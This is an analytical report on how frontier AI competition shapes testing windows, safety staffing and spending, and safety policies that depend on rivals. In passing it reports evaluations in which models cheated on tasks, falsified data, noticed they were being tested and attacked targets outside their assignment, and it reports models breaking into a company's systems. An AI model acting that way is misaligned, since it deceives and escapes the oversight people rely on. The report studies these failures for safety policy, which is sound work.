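The general rise in release frequency fits the record better than individual lead changes do. Most of the fall in testing time, from six months to less than two weeks, happened between GPT-4 and o1-preview. During those 18 months, other companies reached the frontier, the lead began to change hands and developers released models more often, so the dates do not show which of these changes shortened testing. But the pace of releases alone makes six months of testing very hard to sustain. OpenAI has recently improved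 on its own best model about every 57 days, so if it tested each one for six months, it would have three models waiting at any time. The frontier is rising by 14 ECI points a year, so it would rise about 7 points while each model was being tested, which is more than the winning margin in any company-level lead change so far.

A few more weeks of testing would set a developer back much less. If OpenAI had delayed GPT-6 Astra by 25 days, Apollo would have had 28 days to test it instead of three. Assuming Anthropic kept to its own schedule, Astra would still have taken first place and held it for 42 days instead of 67. Whether those 25 days in first place were worth more to OpenAI than the extra tests depends on what it earned from being first, which it has not published.

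The most useful testing windows are those of the eleven models that took first place from another company, but the two tables cover only three of these models: o1-mini, o3 and Astra. The tables have no figure for GPT-5.2 Pro or for any of the Claude or Gemini models that took the lead.

### Other reasons for shorter windows

Automation lets testers do in days what used to take weeks. When METR looked for cheating by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an AI monitor checked 385 test runs and flagged 27. People reviewed only those 27 and confirmed cheating in 14. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards on many different requests. That would take about 29 days on 1,000 chips, or about three days on 10,000. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the safeguard testing as more intensive than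 for any earlier release.

Testers are also more likely to find rare faults if they can do more runs in the time they have. In one of Apollo's simulated tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. With only 100 runs, Apollo would have had about a 16 percent chance of seeing even one case. Apollo was able to do those 10,000 runs and another 20,000 for comparison in the three days because OpenAI let it use the model heavily. A tester with a month but a tight usage cap might have learned less.

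Automation helps less when testers have to design a new test. Apollo wanted to run further experiments after what it saw in Opus 4.6, but it expected them to take a long time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. More testing time would have helped, but more computing power might not have.

A model that is only slightly better than its predecessor needs fewer new tests. METR treated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as a small improvement on GPT-5. It estimated that the new model had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares the model with Fable 5, which was already on sale and more capable overall.

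This reasoning works only while the steps stay small, and it does not explain Astra's three days. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls Astra a significant step up in cyber capabilities and the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level in that area. Small steps also add up, so a model that barely differs from its predecessor may still differ greatly from the last model that outsiders examined at length.

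**Testing during training.** A model that gets only a short test period before release may already have been tested for a long time during development. OpenAI required Astra to pass alignment tests before staff could use it widely as a coding agent. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was still testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants outside testers to work inside the companies with the same access as employees.

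OpenAI took a step towards this on 16 November 2026, when it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but pointed out that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised in September. If testers do get permanent access, the length of testing before release will be a much worse measure of their work, because they won't start from scratch with each model.

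**More expensive evaluations.** More capable models need harder tests, which are expensive to build and run. Chris Canal, who heads the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a more difficult version of one cybersecurity benchmark would require buying information about unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens (the small units of text that models process) for a single attempt at a task, more than in any of its earlier evaluations. These demands mean that testers can do less in the time they have, particularly if they share a capped connection, but they don't give developers a reason to allow less time.

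Astra's reasoning mentioned that it was being tested in 41 percent of Apollo's samples, compared with 28 percent for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At Astra's highest setting, the figure was 51 percent. Apollo concluded that because of this and the limited testing time, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. In UK AISI's simulated exercises, Astra attacked internet targets outside its assignment, but it often suspected that it was in a simulation. UK AISI was still running follow-up experiments on this when OpenAI released the model.

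More testing time does not always solve such problems. METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. It estimated that the model could complete 11-hour tasks half the time if cheating counted as failure, and tasks of more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success, but it considered neither figure reliable. It also warned that outsiders would need deep access to a company's internal systems to determine whether future models were learning to hide bad behaviour from monitors.

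Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that testers have to stay on good terms with the companies because access is voluntary. Chan thinks this leads to both short testing windows and limited access. If so, testers might get little time even without a race, since nobody can insist on more. Competition would then determine how much a company gains by releasing early.

These explanations don't exclude competition. A company may automate its tests because it wants to release sooner, or divide its progress into small steps so it always has something new to sell.

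### Time per release and time per year

A developer that releases more models can test each for less time and still do more testing overall. In the comparison of METR's tests above, the overlapping windows for o1-mini and o1-preview cover 15 days of 2024, while the four windows in 2025 total 71 days. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists every evaluation METR has published, including one report produced in partnership with developers in 2023, three in 2024 and six in 2025. Some of these reports came out after the model's release.

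By late September 2026, METR had published only two such reports that year, on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. But it also carried out two broader risk assessments, one from February to March and the other from August to October. Counting only pre-release tests would miss most of this work. The kind of access METR gets has also changed. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that for GPT-5, METR used AI to review the model's reasoning and had OpenAI answer a list of questions about whether the results could be misleading.

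More testing per year does not fully make up for less testing per release. Suppose a dangerous ability takes testers 30 days to find. A company that releases one model a year and tests it for 60 days will find it. A company that releases six models a year and tests each for 20 days does twice as much testing in total, but will miss the ability every time if testers start over with each model. If they can continue from where they stopped, they will find it during the second test, after the first model is on sale.

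### What companies would have to publish

Planned release dates would be the most valuable missing information, because without them nobody can tell whether a company cut testing short or had always planned a short test. Suppose a company plans 21 days of testing for each of ten models. Testing lasts an average of 18 days for the five models with no new rival ahead, and 12 days for the five where a rival took first place during testing. Ordinary changes of plan would then account for three lost days per model, and the lead change for up to six more. The comparison would need many releases, and it would miss any company that planned short tests because it expected to be overtaken.

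Companies would also have to report when each tester gained access, which version the tester used and when the company finished the version it released. The number of days would not be enough to show how much work went into each testing period, so companies would also need to report the number of test runs, the usage caps and the staff time. A list of tests that were planned but dropped would show what was left out because of the deadline. For models that a company uses internally before release, the record should start before that use begins. It should also give both dates when a release has two stages, as with GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released to a small group (*GPT-5.6 Preview System Card*, 2026) 13 days before general release.

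Outsiders would need a way to check these records. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that the developer file a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact model, with an auditor. The developer could then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed number of days, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90. The filing would also establish when testing could have begun and whether the company later released a different version. An auditor could also hold the planned release date and publish it after the launch, so that competitors would not learn it in advance.

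Testers would also have to be free to publish their side. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams. METR did not change its conclusions, but notes that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on confidential information. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, which is sensible for security flaws but gives a company some control over when bad news appears. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and others, calls for evaluators inside companies to disclose their methods, their findings and the nature of their access. If evaluators also disclosed the dates of their access, outsiders could compare testing windows across developers without relying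 on leaks.

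## Staff and computing power given to safety

A developer under pressure could keep its test schedule but cut long-term safety research, because outsiders might not notice the cut for years. Frontier developers publish very little about how many people or chips they assign to this research. The best-known exception is a promise OpenAI made in 2023.

### The 20 percent promise

In July 2023, during the fourth month of GPT-4's 352-day lead, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years.

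Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received anything close to that amount. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told the magazine that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Nobody had settled how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant equal amounts each year, or very little at first and most of it in the fourth year. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned that month and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Voss (2026) reports in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* that Leike also said safety had lost out to products, and that OpenAI disputed this. OpenAI then dissolved the team, less than a year after founding it.

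Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, a fixed number of chips would soon have become a small part of its total. The table uses estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. It values the promise at roughly 20 percent of the 2023 figure, or 20,600 chips.

| Year | OpenAI's computing capacity | Share that 20,600 chips would make up |
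|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 103,000 | 20% |
| 2024 | 386,000 | 5.3% |
| 2025 | 1.7 million | 1.2% |

Keeping the share at 20 percent would have taken 340,000 chips in 2025.

The timing gives the pessimistic hypothesis some support. OpenAI made the promise during the longest lead on record, and the shortages Leike complained of came in the same months that Anthropic first overtook it. But the team may have lost computing power because it no longer had its strongest advocate. Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, had voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and Altman was back within days.

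### What happens when a team closes

OpenAI has closed at least two more teams of this kind. In October 2024 it disbanded AGI Readiness, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI, when the team's head, Miles Brundage, left. In early 2026 it closed Mission Alignment, a team of seven whose leader became "chief futurist", according to Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026).

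All three closures came while OpenAI was in first place on the ECI, so none was a direct response to having just lost the lead. This is only weak evidence against the pessimistic hypothesis, because OpenAI has held first place 81 percent of the time. Three closures on random dates would have about an even chance of all falling while it led.

Closing a team doesn't necessarily reduce the number of people working on safety. OpenAI moved members of the Superalignment team to other groups, and in 2026 it still listed eight safety subteams and projects, including two on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model). Digital Watch's *AI safety push sees Anthropic and OpenAI recruit explosives specialists* describes OpenAI hiring to expand Preparedness, its team for catastrophic risks, while Anthropic looked for an expert on chemical weapons and explosives. But merging a safety team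 into other groups can remove its separate claim on resources, because a researcher inside a product group has to compete for chips with colleagues who have a launch date.

### Counting the people

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI together had about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4 percent, according to the March 2026 Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), as cited in Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*. OpenAI had roughly 200 of them and xAI two or three, which leaves about 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together.

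These numbers depend heavily on who counts as safety staff, and Olson's method is not public. A year earlier, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated, partly from published research, that OpenAI had 15 full-time technical safety researchers and Google DeepMind had 30. OpenAI's safety staff can't plausibly have grown thirteenfold in a year, so the higher count probably includes people who run tests, build filters or write policy.

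AI developers could disclose how many people work on safety, but most have chosen not to. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, grades nine developers. Its survey asked for the number of technical staff on each safety team, and five companies answered the survey. Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number, "10+", for a team that works on immediate product safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams without giving their sizes.

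Headcounts probably overstate safety's share of resources, because salaries are a small part of what these companies spend. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) reported that OpenAI was offering a base salary of $295,000 to $445,000 for a specialist in biological and chemical risks. If all 373 people in Olson's count earned the top of that range, their base pay would total $166 million a year. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in one quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Stock awards would raise the total for pay, but not enough to match Anthropic's spending on computing.

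### Money and chips

Public accounts of AI developers' spending don't list safety separately. Epoch AI has divided the spending of Anthropic and the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax into computing power for research, other computing power, staff and everything else. Anthropic's expenses for 2025 were about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training models. Some of that training was presumably for safety experiments, but the public figures don't show how much.

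Stock market listings may not reveal much about safety spending. US accounting rules require a company to report its total research expense, but not the part that went to safety. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, describes a legal duty to balance stockholders' interests with the responsible development of AI, but that duty sets no minimum for safety spending. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company about to sell shares has a reason to play this down, however much it actually spends. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, adds that both Anthropic and OpenAI need steadily better models to justify their valuations. They would face that pressure even if the lead never changed hands.

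In March 2026, OpenAI's nonprofit foundation committed to investing at least $1 billion within a year. One core area is "AI resilience", which includes independent testing and safety research, but the foundation has not said how much of the money will go to it. The grants also do not take chips or researchers away from OpenAI's next model, so they are a poor guide to how the company divides its own resources.

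OpenAI's jailbreak search for GPT-5.6 used 700,000 GPU hours, equal to about 80 chips running for a year. This is the clearest measured figure for computing power given to safety. If the chips were H100s, OpenAI could have done the same work in 25 minutes with its entire 2025 capacity. Gan assumes that safety gets 5 percent of computing power, which would mean 85,000 chips running all year, about a thousand times as many. The jailbreak search was only one part of OpenAI's safety work, so this comparison does not disprove the 5 percent figure, but no developer has published anything that would confirm it.

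AI companies are also disclosing less information. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that their average transparency score fell from 58 to 40 in 2025, with computing power among the areas they disclosed least about.

### Rising totals and falling shares

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing fourfold each year, and OpenAI's threefold. At these rates, a safety budget can grow quickly and still shrink as a share of spending. Suppose a company spends $10 billion in a quarter and gives 5 percent of it, or $500 million, to safety. If it doubles that safety budget in a year while total spending quadruples, safety gets $1 billion out of $40 billion, or 2.5 percent. The company could truthfully announce that it had doubled its safety spending even though safety's share had halved.

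Safety's share of staff could also fall as companies grow. Intelligibberish puts OpenAI's workforce at about 4,500, with plans for 8,000. About 200 safety staff would be 4.4 percent of the current workforce but 2.5 percent of the planned one, and OpenAI would need to hire about 155 more to keep the share level. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that sales and related jobs had grown in a year from 17 to 31 percent of openings at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 percent at OpenAI. Research of every kind made up 12 percent of openings at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI. Openings are a rough measure of hiring, since one advertisement can lead to ten hires or none, but they suggest that both companies are growing fastest in sales.

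Whether the total or the share of resources given to safety matters more depends on the work. Inventing a way to detect deception takes the same staff and computing power however many customers a company has, so a bigger total helps even if the share is falling. Monitoring takes more resources with every AI agent a company runs, so a safety budget that grows more slowly than the business will cover a shrinking fraction of those agents. The share is the better measure of how a company responds to competition, because a growing company can increase everything without choosing between safety and speed.

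The only measurements of safety's share of labs' work that go back several years are of publications. For *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, Finke had an AI model classify the titles of 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 posts on Anthropic's blog and 233 Google DeepMind papers. Safety's share of these publications rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic.

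These trends may have little to do with how much effort companies put into safety. Readers pointed out that Finke had missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where much of its safety research appears. Companies also keep most of their work on improving language models secret, so published research is a biased sample. If a company becomes more secretive about capabilities because rivals are close, safety's share of its publications will rise even if it does no more safety research. Finke describes the measurement as accurate but its connection to the question that matters as doubtful.

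### What counts as safety work

Much safety work also improves products. Training models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as alignment research, and it helped turn language models into chatbots that people wanted to use. A company of 1,000 people might have 30 studying deception and 100 training models to follow instructions. Safety staff would make up 3 percent of the company if only the first group counts, or 13 percent if both do.

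A company hurried by competition has little reason to cut safety work that also improves its product. It would instead cut research whose benefits come late or never, such as the kind OpenAI's Superalignment team did. A broad measure of safety spending could then rise while spending on the research most exposed to competition fell.

AI systems now do some safety work, which makes headcounts from different years hard to compare. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it has a project on automating alignment research. It also monitors its standard internal coding agents with a system built on one of its most capable kinds of model, which reads the agents' reasoning and flags suspicious actions. This monitoring uses more computing power as the agents do more work, but the number of people maintaining it may hardly change. The share of staff working on safety could therefore fall while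 the share of computing power used for safety rises, and public figures would show only the fall in staff.

### Do leaders spend more than followers?

Nobody can compare the companies' safety budgets, so the closest substitute is the Future of Life Institute's index. Seven experts grade each company on 37 indicators, such as its tests for dangerous capabilities, safety research and protection for whistleblowers. Scores run from 0 to 4.3. The table lists them beside the time each company spent in first place on the ECI between March 2023 and 9 November 2026. The earlier scores come from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

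| Company | Days in first place | Score, December 2025 | Score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 210 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1,087 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 39 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 0 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 0 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | 0 | – | 0.33 |

The three companies that have held the lead take the top three places in the index. If position and safety were unrelated, the chance of this would be 1 in 84. The few figures on safety staff fit this pattern, with about 200 people at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, where the index found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. The pattern does not hold among the three leaders, because OpenAI has led five times as long as Anthropic but scores lower.

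The index grades practices, though, and partly rewards openness. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covers the results, in which the five companies that answered the survey received the five highest scores. A secretive company with a large safety budget would score badly. The July edition also added indicators for safety incidents and military use, so small changes in scores since December mean little.

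Leading may not be the reason for the higher scores either. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had founders who worried about advanced AI before their companies led the field. More capable models also need more safety work, which would raise spending at the frontier regardless of which company led. Meta fits this explanation, because its score rose as its models approached the frontier and legal deadlines in the US and Europe came closer, although it had never held first place. Money alone does not explain the ranking, because Meta and xAI can afford far larger safety teams than Z.ai.

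The comparison also doesn't show how lead changes affect safety investment, because leaders could devote more to safety than followers while every company devotes less than it would if the lead were secure. Measuring that effect would require following the same companies as the lead moved between them. The index is too young for this, because the leading company changed only once between the start of December 2025 and 3 June 2026, when the institute stopped collecting evidence for the July edition.

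If the three leading companies had reported each quarter since spring 2023 what share of their resources went to safety, researchers would have about 45 figures to compare with the eleven changes in the lead. That might be enough to detect a large cut after a company lost first place, but probably not a small one.

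## Safety policies that depend on what rivals do

Frontier developers disclose little about their safety spending, but they publish policies on the safeguards a dangerous model needs. Some of these policies let a company change its safeguards in response to a competitor's actions. These clauses are direct evidence that developers expect competition to affect their safety decisions, though not that it already has.

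### OpenAI's exception

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two levels of dangerous capability. A "High" model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a "Critical" one could open up new routes. OpenAI promises to have adequate safeguards in place before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it promises them during development as well.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) added an exception that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the exception, including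 from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute.

OpenAI announced the change on 15 April 2025, when Google had led the ECI for 15 days. OpenAI retook the lead with o3 the next day. The timing fits the pessimistic hypothesis, but a company would probably need more than two weeks to rewrite such a policy. The exception also doesn't require the careless rival to be ahead.

OpenAI's leaders make the final decision, with advice from an internal safety group. The public announcement is therefore the most useful of the four conditions to outsiders, because they could at least see that OpenAI had used the exception and argue about whether it was justified.

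### Anthropic's policy before and after February 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

Anthropic later added an exception to that commitment too. In a footnote to the May 2025 version of its policy, it wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It would then acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to regulate. The May version changed only the policy's treatment of insider threats, so the footnote was already in force in March, before OpenAI announced its own exception.

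The revision of 24 February 2026 changed what Anthropic does by default. The earlier policy already took rivals into account: Anthropic would pause if its safeguards were inadequate, unless a rival's conduct justified lowering the requirement. Now it promises to delay its most advanced models only if its competitors are far behind or have strong safeguards.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. In biology, models passed most of the quick tests, and laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time the trials finished. Second, the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules. Third, a single company might be unable to meet the requirements for later models. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND called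 protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

Only the third reason is about acting alone, and none is about losing first place, which Anthropic had last held more than 17 months earlier. But Semafor reported that competition was part of the thinking, and one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out three situations in which competitors affect Anthropic's obligations. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that have roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. The last row of the table shows the case that none of the three situations covers.

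| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay if necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | Safeguards at least as good as theirs | Yes |
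| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| A close race with at least one careless competitor | Nothing specific to this case | It may, but has not promised to |

Frequent lead changes make the first promise unlikely to apply. Company leads have typically lasted about twelve weeks, and a rival's unreleased model can end one without warning, as GPT-6 Astra did a day after Anthropic released Fable 5.1. The promise does not apply if Anthropic is unsure whether its lead is safe, and it is hard to see how it could have clear evidence of that.

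Anthropic promises to slow down when its rivals are far behind and waiting is least likely to lose it the lead. This is closer to how the leader behaves in Armstrong and colleagues' race model. Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing implies the opposite policy, because its leader waits only for a rival that is close behind.

The second promise stops binding Anthropic if even one rival has a highly capable model and weak protections. xAI, which has a very small safety staff, could be that rival if its models catch up.

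The revision also strengthened some commitments. Anthropic now plans to maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do. The old footnote would have allowed it to lower them. If the company decides to go ahead mainly because other developers' models are dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company's mission, must both approve. It must also publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'. These comparisons appear in risk reports every three to six months, which is less often than Anthropic has recently beaten its own record, about every ten weeks. However, it promises a separate analysis for any model that is significantly more capable.

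### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind made a broader reservation in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It described some protections as recommendations for the whole industry, and its own adoption of them could depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This reservation could apply even if no rival had released anything dangerous.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from the same month, depended on rivals' actions less openly. Its most serious category covered models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. If a competitor had already released a model that enabled the same attack, Meta's model might no longer meet that definition, and Meta could have put it in a lower category without invoking any exception.

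These companies' wording differs mainly in what a competitor has to do and how visible the response would be. OpenAI's exception requires a competitor to release a model and OpenAI to announce its response publicly. Anthropic's old footnote could have applied to a model that a competitor had not yet finished. Meta's definition could have lowered the standard without an announcement, so it would have been the hardest for outsiders to check.

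### How one careless release can lower the standard

More competitors and more releases make it more likely that someone will trigger such a clause. Between January 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic and Google together released 15 models that beat their developer's previous record, or about one every six weeks. If each release by a rival had a 5 percent chance of lacking comparable safeguards, the chance of at least one such release would be 23 percent over five releases and 54 percent over fifteen.

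OpenAI's condition requires it to remain more protective than the company it is responding to. This prevents an endless downward spiral, but OpenAI can still drop to just above the least careful company. The announcement also has no rule for raising the requirements again if the rival improves, so a brief lapse by one company could have a lasting effect on another.

The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. Suppose three companies sell equally capable models, and attackers use whichever has the weakest safeguards. The chance of a disaster is 10 percent a year if any of the three is weak and 1 percent if all are strong. Once one company has weak safeguards, the other two add no risk by weakening theirs to the same level, but the first company can then no longer reduce the risk by strengthening its own. Each company can truthfully say that its own contribution is negligible,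 while together they keep the risk ten times as high as it could be.

This reasoning also depends on the models being equally dangerous. A company that overtakes its rival has a more capable model, which may help with attacks that the rival's model cannot. If it does, the rival's poor safeguards don't justify removing protections against those attacks. The difference in danger may be small when the new leader is only a point or two ahead on the ECI, but general scores are a poor guide to what a model can do in biology or hacking. OpenAI would need to compare the two models on the specific danger before using its exception.

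### The companies' defence

Anthropic argues that a promise to stop regardless of what others do could make the world less safe. If careful developers pause while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes the company as saying that a pause by one developer "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider public discussion the company wants.

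The strength of this defence depends on who would take over. If Anthropic paused, the lead would probably pass to OpenAI, which scores somewhat lower in the Future of Life Institute's safety index. The defence is much weaker for OpenAI, because its likely successor is Anthropic, a more careful company by these grades. But the grades are only a rough guide, and a much less careful developer could take the lead in future.

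A pause by one company may slow its rivals as well as change the companies' order. In Gan's model, the rivals slow down somewhat, which lowers the risk, but by far less than a rule that applied to all of them would.

Competitors can copy good practices as well as bad ones. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of its first one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that to encourage this, he asks new employees who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice. Amodei believes this "race to the top" works best from first place, but concedes that leading also speeds up the whole field. The third situation in Anthropic's policy puts the same idea in writing, but only for safeguards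 that are no more burdensome for Anthropic than for the competitor. Competition may therefore quickly spread safety measures that are easy to adopt while doing little for burdensome ones, such as long delays.

### Proposals to slow everyone down

If each company's restraint depends on the others, an obvious answer is a rule that applies to them all. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They asked for the means to slow down, which people in rival companies can agree on more easily than a particular speed.

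Amodei called for a slowdown in September, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the call. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reports that policymakers' reactions were mixed. Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of frontier development as a whole.

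The speed limit Amodei wants in law would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, which Parekh, citing Reuters, notes is far shorter. One would expect this gap from a company that thinks restraint is worthwhile but can't hold back much unless its rivals do too.

A wait of 60 to 90 days is longer than the seven weeks for which the median leading model stays in first place. But it would not directly cost a company its lead, because the company could release and sell the new model in the meantime. The cost to a company that waited alone would depend on how much the model speeds up research:

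| Increase in research speed from the new model | Progress lost in a 14-day wait | Progress lost in a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 days | 18 days |
| 100% | 14 days | 90 days |

These figures are in days of progress at the old speed. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, 18 days equal 0.7 points, which is more than the new leader's margin in only one of the eleven company-level lead changes. Ninety days equal 3.5 points, more than the margin in nine of them. A company could therefore accept the longer wait alone while models speed up research only a little, but it would probably lose the lead once models doubled the speed of research, which is when the wait matters most for safety. If every company had to wait, none would fall far behind another.

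Such a law would need to define "much stronger". Developers already release many small improvements, and a company could avoid the wait by splitting one large improvement into several smaller ones that each fall below the limit. Counting the total gain since the last wait would close this loophole.

Foreign developers are a harder problem. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the US lead over China allows, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average. If each 90-day wait delayed US developers by its full length, three waits would use up that lead. Mowshowitz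 (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, without arguing for it.

### The White House accord

The White House accord of September 2026 also applies to several companies at once, but it covers safety controls rather than speed. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that each company agreed to set up strong internal controls, have an independent auditor check whether they work, and create a board committee to review the results. The accord is voluntary for now, though it leaves open the possibility of turning these steps into law. President Trump called it "morally binding". Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, report that he also told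 reporters the companies would be "policing each other".

A company could pass every audit and still release models as fast as it liked, but the audits could help with policies that depend on what rivals do. Anthropic's second promise requires strong evidence that its competitors have contained the risk, and good audits could provide it. But the auditors report to each company's board, so competitors would learn the results only if the companies published them or the government passed them on.

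Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that any such arrangement can work without penalties. Amodei compares independent monitoring of AI companies to bank supervision, and Karpf replies that banks listen to their supervisors because the government can punish them. Karpf also points out that Anthropic did not delay its stock market listing despite Amodei's worries.

### Regulatory capture and antitrust

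Some critics suspect that the companies want rules to protect their own position. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. Scientific American described similar suspicions about Anthropic's earlier call for a pause, which came days after the company confidentially filed for its stock market listing.

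The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. Risk assessments and audits cost a small developer a larger share of its budget, so they could discourage new competitors. The speed limit would most constrain whichever company had the strongest new model, since that company would gain the most from using the model in research. But a limit that slowed everyone equally would preserve the existing order, and Anthropic was roughly tied for first place when Amodei proposed it. The proposal could be right even if the motive were self-interested, but such a motive is a good reason to have someone other than the leading companies write the details.

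The companies also face legal risks if they agree with each other to slow down. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

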